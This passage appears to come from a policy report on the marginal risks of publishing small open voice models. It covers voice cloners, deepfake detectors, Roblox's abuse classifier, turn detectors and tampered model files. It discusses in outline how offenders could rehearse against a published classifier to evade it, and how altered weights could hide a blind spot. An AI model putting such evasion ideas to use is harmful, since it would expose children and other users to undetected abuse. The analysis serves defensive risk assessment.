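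Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams and fraud as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Hugging Face has listed one version of the speech generator Qwen3-TTS at 2.36 million downloads and Fish Audio's S2 Pro at 395,000, but these figures don't measure misuse because they include everyone from audiobook makers to hobbyists. Police forces could help by recording which tool a suspect had installed or paid for whenever they seize a computer. Even a few hundred such records would be better evidence of the marginal risk of open cloners than any number of individual stories.

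Without those records, the best available evidence is how easily a scammer could have cloned a voice without downloading a model. In March 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six companies' voice-cloning products. Four of the companies, including ElevenLabs and Speechify, let its staff clone a voice from public audio without any technical check that the speaker had consented. While hosted services were that permissive, downloading a cloner gave a scammer privacy and freedom from account bans, but few new abilities.

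Speechify has since started requiring the speaker to record consent live at a microphone. As more hosts do the same, a scammer has more to gain from a cloner with no checks, so the marginal risk of open cloners as a group may rise even if the models don't improve.

### What detectors miss without any insider knowledge

Someone who has a detector's weights can search for its weak points in private, which is the main argument for keeping detectors secret. How much the weights help an attacker depends on how well the detector works against people who know nothing about it, and detectors of synthetic speech often work badly even against them.

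A detector learns to recognise traces that particular speech generators leave in a recording. A new generator may leave different traces, and a telephone line can remove the ones the detector would recognise. For example, a line that carries 8,000 samples a second can't carry sound above 4,000 hertz, so a detector that relies on higher frequencies won't work on it. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) collected recordings of politicians and celebrities from the internet, about half of them fake, and found that published detectors' error rates were up to ten times as high on these recordings as on the usual laboratory test.

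Newer detectors have the same problem with newer fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio that people had encountered online during 2024. It measured each detector's AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. The AUC of leading open audio detectors was 48 percent lower on these recordings than on earlier benchmarks. A detector with an AUC close to 1, which is a perfect score, would drop to about 0.5, which is what guessing gives.

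Commercial detectors did better on the same material, and so did open detectors that the researchers had retrained on part of it, but neither group matched human forensic analysts. This is some evidence that private data and regular updates help, but weaker evidence that secrecy does, because retraining improved detectors whose weights were public. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard, tested 12 open detectors and three commercial ones on 14 collections of recordings, and many made frequent errors on speech unlike their training data.

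A scammer with one chance to fool a bank may succeed without studying the detector, just by using a recent voice generator over an ordinary phone line. A detector's published weights would help most when the detector is good and the scammer has already failed to get past it. Few detectors at present fit that description.

### Abuse that a classifier misses by chance

Abuse classifiers differ in that most of the people they catch weren't trying to avoid them, but they still miss a good deal. According to its model card, version 3 of Roblox's voice safety classifier catches 75.2 percent of abuse in Polish and 67.9 percent in English, but only 32.9 percent in Turkish and 29.5 percent in Czech, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless speech.

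A Czech speaker who knows nothing about this model therefore has a 70 percent chance of avoiding detection after one abusive remark. Repetition reduces that chance, but by less than it would if the misses were independent, because a speaker whose accent or slang causes one miss will probably cause another. If they were independent, the model would miss three abusive remarks in a row about 35 percent of the time in Czech and 3 percent of the time in English.

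With the weights, an offender could test remarks on the model beforehand and evade the classifier more reliably. This could greatly help an adult who plans to approach children over several weeks, but it wouldn't help a teenager who loses his temper during a game, since he won't test his insults first. Without the weights, the adult would expect the classifier to catch two out of three remarks in English. The published recall figures understate the marginal risk from the small group of offenders who plan ahead and overstate it from everyone else.

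Roblox has published three versions since 2024, so it evidently hasn't seen enough evasion to stop. But Roblox would have difficulty noticing evasion, because when people learn to evade the classifier, it records less abuse. User reports are a better check because they don't depend on the classifier. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) says that abuse reports per hour of speech in the United States fell by more than half after the company first deployed the system and began notifying users. It gives no later figure that would show whether publication had any effect.

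### How a platform can publish one model and run another

A platform can publish a classifier that differs from the one it uses to protect its users. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) announced the first public version of its classifier and said that the company was already testing significant improvements to it. People who downloaded the public version could study Roblox's approach, but not the improved system that would soon moderate their speech.

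Version 3 is also smaller than Roblox's own system. Roblox first trained a larger model, then trained a smaller one to reproduce its scores, a process called distillation. The smaller model is cheaper to run and suits a small platform, while the larger one stays on Roblox's servers. ROOST lists the public model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so other companies can put it into commercial products.

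The public and private models may be more alike than they sound. Roblox says its internal models have grown from 94.6 million weights to 320 million and now cover eight kinds of violation. The public version 3 has about 300 million weights and covers the same eight. Since the student learned to imitate the teacher, it will probably miss much of the same speech. Someone who practiced against the public model might not get past the private one, but would do better than someone who was guessing.

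For more protection, a platform could train its published and private models on different recordings, or publish a version only after replacing it. It could also combine the private model's score with account histories, which an offender can't test against using a downloaded model.

These precautions also limit what well-meaning outsiders can learn. A Czech parents' group could measure the public classifier's recall, but the result wouldn't show how well Roblox protects Czech children. Roblox could largely solve this by testing the public and private models on the same recordings and publishing both sets of results. It could also report how often clips that fool the public model also fool the private one, which would show how much protection the separation provides.

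### The marginal risk of five components

The table below applies Kapoor and colleagues' test to five kinds of small voice model. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement, of what one more release would have added in late 2026.

| Component | Possible harm, and to whom | Substitutes | Remaining defences | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn detector | Smoother scam calls, to the people who answer them | Silence timers, hosted detectors, other downloads | Call blocking, calling back on a known number | Negligible |
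| Abuse classifier | Offenders who rehearse until it misses them, to children and other users | Trial and error on the live service | A different private model, account histories, user reports, human moderators | Very small for impulsive abuse, larger for planned grooming |
| Emotion classifier | Hidden scoring of mood, to employees, job applicants and customers | Commercial products, other open classifiers | Bans and disclosure rules where they exist, complaints from staff | Small for large employers, somewhat larger for people no supplier would serve |
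| Speaker recogniser | Exposure of anonymous speakers, to whistle-blowers and people in hiding | Other open recognisers, forensic laboratories, people who know the voice | Disguising the voice, laws on voiceprints | Small for another release of similar quality, though the harm to one person can be severe |
| Voice encoder | Fraud and fake recordings, to the person copied and anyone who trusts the voice | Public cloners, hosted services with weak checks | Calling back, delays on large payments, consent checks by hosts | Small if public cloners are as good, substantial if they aren't |

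The emotion classifier and the speaker recogniser get low ratings mainly because similar models are already public. This defence would have been weak for the first developer to publish a good model, but every later one can use it, even if each model improves a little on the last. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem of accumulating risk. A developer could guard against it by comparing a new model with those available two or three years earlier as well as with current ones.

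Who might misuse a component matters as much as what it can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends considering together where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can cope. The list is useful for small models too. An employer and a stalker could run the same speaker recogniser, but a law on voiceprints might stop only the employer.

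Defences against voice cloning depend heavily on the victim. A bank can call the customer back, delay a large transfer and train its staff to distrust a familiar voice. A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson asking for bail money has to think of calling him back while she is frightened. If a published encoder is the first to copy voices well in her language, it could expose her to a kind of fraud that English speakers have had several years to learn about.

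## What goes wrong when others deploy a published classifier

Most people who download an abuse classifier want to protect somebody, but they can still punish the wrong users. They get the weights without the moderators, thresholds and test recordings that the developer relied on. People who would regulate use instead of publication assume that deployers can prevent this kind of harm. Roblox's voice safety classifier is a good test of that assumption, because Roblox has published enough detail to estimate what would happen on another platform.

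### Roblox's rules in somebody else's product

The first public version covered only English. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* reports that version 2 caught nearly twice as much English abuse at the same false positive rate.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 2,374 hours | More than 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours |
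| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Weights | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | About 300 million |
| Types of violation | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| English recall at a 1 percent false positive rate | 30.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The types of violation come from Roblox's rules, which suit a games platform with many children. Version 3 gives separate scores for requests for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal or regulated goods, dating and romance, profanity, and disruptive noise. A dating app that used it unchanged would flag flirting between its users. The app could ignore the romance score and act only on the harassment score, but Roblox publishes one combined result for all the categories except disruptive noise, so nobody outside the company can look up how much harassment the model catches.

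Roblox's rules also change. When they did, some labels on its older recordings became obsolete, so the company gave version 2 an extra output for the old policy. This let the model learn from those recordings without applying the old rules. A platform with different rules could do something similar, but it would need its own labelled speech.

Most of Roblox's labels came from software. For version 1, Roblox split voice chat at the silences, transcribed each piece with a public speech recogniser and ran the transcript through its text filter. If the recogniser got words wrong because of a speaker's accent, the label could be wrong and the classifier could learn the mistake. Roblox has since added human-labelled speech, including 29,000 hours for version 3, which should correct some of these errors.

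### Ten thousand clips in English and Czech

Roblox set a separate threshold for each language, so version 3 has a false positive rate of 1 percent in both English and Czech. Its recall is 67.9 percent in English but only 29.5 percent in Czech.

Suppose another voice-chat app runs the model on 10,000 English clips, of which 200 break the rules. The model catches about 136 of the 200. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless clips, or 1 percent, so about 42 percent of the flagged clips are harmless. With the same mix of clips in Czech, the model catches only 59 of the 200 and still flags 98 harmless clips, so 62 percent of the flagged clips are harmless.

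Roblox's precision figures are higher than this because its test sets contained more abuse. Recall, precision and the false positive rate together determine the share of test clips that were abusive. The table gives that share for six languages, along with the precision recalculated for an app where 2 percent of clips break the rules.

| Language | Recall | Precision in Roblox's test | Abusive share of the test clips | Precision at 2 percent abusive |
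|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% | 61% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% | 58% |
| German | 67.4% | 66.5% | 3% | 58% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% | 43% |
| Turkish | 32.9% | 60.8% | 5% | 40% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% | 38% |

When abuse is equally common in both languages, the classifier's flags are more likely to be right in German than in Russian. A developer who compared only the published precision would conclude that the Russian flags are more trustworthy.

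An app that muted a speaker after every flag would make dozens of mistakes in either language. Waiting for three flags would only partly solve this. A user who never breaks the rules but speaks 200 clips (50 minutes at 15 seconds each) would have a 32 percent chance of collecting three flags if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, so most users would be safer than that figure suggests, while a few whose accent or microphone causes more errors could be suspended repeatedly.

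The flags are more useful if a moderator listens to the clips before the app punishes anyone. In English the moderator would check 234 clips instead of 10,000 and uphold 136 of the flags. In Czech the moderator would check 157 clips, but the classifier would miss 141 abusive ones. Czech users would have to report most abuse themselves, even on a platform that advertised automatic protection.

About 57 percent of the clips in the test set for version 1 of Roblox's classifier broke the rules, according to its model card. Roblox warned that false positives were more likely in ordinary voice chat, where violations are rarer. It therefore began with conservative thresholds and used the classifier to send users notifications. A separate model decides the consequences, starting with warnings and moving to harsher penalties if the behaviour continues. Roblox credits the notifications with an early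 15.3 percent fall in reports of severe abuse. The classifier's download doesn't include the separate model, so another platform shouldn't expect the same result from the classifier alone.

### What it takes to set a threshold

A downstream developer can't copy Roblox's thresholds because the model card doesn't list them. Roblox also chose them using private recordings of its own users. On another app, whose users are older or have different microphones, the same threshold might wrongly flag 3 percent of harmless clips instead of 1 percent. In the English example, that would mean 294 wrongly flagged clips instead of 98.

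The developer can choose a new threshold by scoring harmless clips from the app and finding the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. A small sample gives a rough answer. If 10 of 1,000 harmless clips exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Measuring recall takes longer because abuse is rare. To find 200 abusive clips at the rate in the example, someone would have to listen to about 10,000 random clips, or 42 hours of audio at 15 seconds each, and repeat the work for each additional language. Clips reported by users would be quicker to collect but would leave out unreported abuse.

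Mistakes in the surrounding software can also reduce protection. The functions that Roblox supplies for loading audio cut each file to 30 seconds, so an app that sent one-minute clips would leave half the conversation unchecked. Roblox also runs a voice activity detector before its classifier, and this step made the system more reliable for people with noisy microphones. A developer who omits it is using the model under different conditions from Roblox.

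A large platform can pay people to listen to 42 hours of speech in each language. The small platforms that open safety tools are supposed to help may find this harder than installing the model.

### Callers who pause for longer

A badly chosen threshold in a turn detector can make a phone line unusable for some callers, though it can't get them banned. The best measurement of this problem involves people who stutter. During a block, a speaker knows what to say but can't get the next sound out, and may fall silent.

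*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang et al., 2023) studied the software that Apple's speech system used to decide when someone had finished a command. Its threshold cut off 3 percent of commands from the general population. The same threshold cut off 23.8 percent of commands recorded by 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. For seven of them, it cut off more than half.

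Lea and colleagues then changed only the threshold. They set it using recordings from 25 other people with mild stutters. Premature endings fell by 79.1 percent, to about 5 percent of commands, but the typical wait after a command rose from 0.45 seconds to 1.67. A threshold based on people with moderate stutters reduced premature endings further, to 2.5 percent, but raised the typical wait to 2.19 seconds.

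More recent studies suggest the problem persists. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter. About 42 percent used no voice AI, and the rest often complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses. The researchers recruited people through speech therapists' networks, so the percentage may not hold for everyone who stutters.

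*People Making Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT Realtime, OpenAI's hosted speech-to-speech model, started talking in 5 percent of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69 percent of those longer than 2.5 seconds. The model takes about a second to respond. By then a speaker who paused briefly has resumed, but someone stuck in a long block is still silent and gets interrupted. This happens with a hosted model, so withholding weights wouldn't prevent it.

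Other groups are at risk too. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, and recommends waiting longer before assuming they have finished speaking. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes an earlier study in which short pauses mid-sentence often triggered the assistant, which frustrated the speakers. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026), the best conversational system's turn-taking score was 0.07 lower for speakers of Indian English than for North Americans, while the human comparison score hardly varied between groups.

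### Who can make the repair

A developer can get most of the improvement that Lea and colleagues achieved without access to the weights. The developer needs the detector's score, control over the threshold and suitable recordings. A hosted service can provide the score, as Cloudflare's copy of Pipecat's smart-turn-v2 does by returning both a yes or no and the probability behind it. If a service returned only the yes or no, the developer could not make this improvement.

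Other settings matter besides the threshold. *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026) lists several that a developer can change, including the delay before a reply and the sensitivity of the voice activity detector. A clinic that raised Smart Turn's threshold for a caller with four-second blocks would still interrupt unless it also extended Pipecat's three-second limit on silence.

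Longer waits annoy other callers, and a better model may not save much time. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured the saving on Turkish conversations. An agent that used only a fixed silence timer had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to keep interruptions to 10 percent of pauses. Adding a text model trained for the task cut the wait by about a tenth of a second. A clinic might do better to let callers ask for more time, so that only those who ask get the slower setting.

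It could also let them press a key when they have finished, which doesn't require a turn detector. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, all 27 people who had a device with a button to hold while speaking found it useful. Some said it made them feel less rushed.

Choosing the threshold well requires recordings of people who pause for longer, and researchers have shared few of these. Toyin and colleagues found that only 23 of 228 papers on stuttered speech had released any code, models or data, although the people they surveyed were very willing to donate recordings. Published test scores are a poor substitute because a clinic has to pick its threshold before it knows which one would work best. Sharon and colleagues instead scored each turn detector at whichever threshold gave it the best result on a given test set, and they warn that the figures are an upper bound.

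A new threshold can also make a damaged system look repaired. In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise kinds of stuttering in podcast clips. They then ran the clips through simulated noise removal, volume adjustment, compression and a voice activity detector that deleted silence. For blocks, one kind of stuttering, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.638 to 0.465. Choosing a new threshold brought it back to 0.630.

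That recovery may mean very little. Blocks occurred in about 46 percent of the clips, so a program that always answered "block" would have an F1 score of 0.629. The classifier's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.724 to 0.620. Retraining on the processed audio raised it only to 0.633, because the processing had removed much of the evidence of blocks. A developer who controls the whole product could run the classifier on the audio before the noise remover alters it. This fix requires neither the weights nor a new threshold.

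Developers therefore need to test the finished agent on audio from their own phone lines. The Tamil turn detector, for example, appeared to lose a little accuracy when it ran with the rest of a live agent's software. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, a difference that a test on clean recordings would miss.

If the model can't tell a long pause from a finished turn, changing its settings can reduce interruptions only by adding delays. To fix this, the developer needs to retrain the model, which requires weights in a suitable format, speech from its users and, ideally, the original training data.

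### Old copies and converted copies

The publisher of a model usually has no list of the people using it, so it can't contact them when it finds a fault. Roblox counts more than 70,000 downloads of its voice classifier since 2024, but it can't tell from that figure which products use the model or which version they run. If Roblox discovered that version 3 wrongly flagged speakers of a particular dialect, it could publish a correction, but the correction might not reach everyone using that version.

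Some platforms would probably be running an older version of the classifier. At a 1 percent false positive rate, version 1 missed 69 percent of English abuse, while version 3 misses 32 percent. Roblox may have changed its test recordings between versions, but a platform that installed the classifier in 2024 and never updated it is probably giving its users much weaker protection than the current version would.

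Hosting doesn't always solve this. Customers who use Cloudflare's copy of Smart Turn v2 can't install Daily's later improvements themselves, and the page has no notice that newer versions exist.

Other developers also convert models into new file formats, and each conversion can fall behind the original. Vokra, which makes software for running speech models, has repackaged Smart Turn v2 and labels the file "a conversion, not a new model". Its page names the source and gives a SHA-256 checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can check that their download matches Vokra's file, but the checksum can't show whether the converted model gives the same answers as Pipecat's. The page reports no accuracy test.

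The developer who converted Daily's Smart Turn v3.2 for Apple devices lists the exact revision of the original on the model's page and compares both models on 1,000 of Daily's test clips. Each was right 92.9 percent of the time and wrongly treated 8.48 percent of unfinished turns as finished. The converted model took 3.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 36.3 for another copy on the same computer. This is good evidence that the conversion worked, but only for that revision. If Daily fixes another fault, someone will have to convert and test the model again.

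Installing the latest version without testing it can also cause problems, because the old threshold may not suit the new model. For example, interruptions on Tamil calls rose between Smart Turn v3.0 and v3.2. A clinic can guard against this by testing every new version on a few hundred of its own labelled recordings before using it on live calls.

### Tampered files and packages

Automatic updates are also risky because they can install malicious code. On 21 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models from many companies. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that this version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. It stole passwords and access keys, and could run even when the user never opened LiteLLM.

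A voice agent could use a program like LiteLLM to reach its language model, and the keys on the agent's server may give access to customer recordings or paid services. An 8-megabyte turn detector can do almost nothing by itself, but it needs other software to run, and that software can do a great deal of damage. LiteLLM isn't a voice model, and there is no evidence that the attack involved one.

The attacker had used a key that the company exposed by mistake in May and never revoked. In its own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company says that its normal release system published the malicious version. That system also signed it, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer") (Cornelißen, 2026). The signature was valid even though the file was dangerous, because a digital signature shows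 only that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

Some older model file formats can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file, so a stranger's copy of a classifier could install malware. Safetensors, the format Roblox uses, stores only numbers and descriptive text, which removes that danger from the weights file. But to run the classifier, a developer also needs Roblox's Python script and several third-party packages, and an attacker could tamper with any of these.

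A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are unaltered. Someone could retrain an abuse classifier to ignore a certain phrase, save it in safetensors and offer it as a faster copy of the original. It might score normally on every public test. Comparing its fingerprint with the original publisher's would reveal the change, if the publisher's fingerprint comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A legitimate conversion also has a different fingerprint from the original, so its users have to trust whoever converted it or repeat the conversion themselves.

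Most downstream developers would do well to install a specific version of each file and package, record the fingerprints, and wait a few days before accepting a routine update. A company that had waited one day in October would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM release. Urgent security fixes are an exception, because waiting leaves a known vulnerability unpatched.

### What a publisher can supply

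Deployers can prevent much of this harm, whatever the law requires of them, but some of the information they need is available only from the publisher. A publisher can supply most of it without releasing private training data:

- Results by group, including accent, age and speech disability as well as language, with the number of test clips and a separate result for each category of abuse.
- The thresholds behind the published results, a worked example for places where abuse is rare, and a warning against punishing anyone on the score alone.
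- Test recordings that people agreed to share, or scripted ones, so that developers can check their installation and compare versions.
- Signed files, with fingerprints posted in more than one place and a list of the exact package versions that the publisher tested.
- Change notices that developers can subscribe to, stating which faults a new version fixes, whether old thresholds still work and when support for a version will end.
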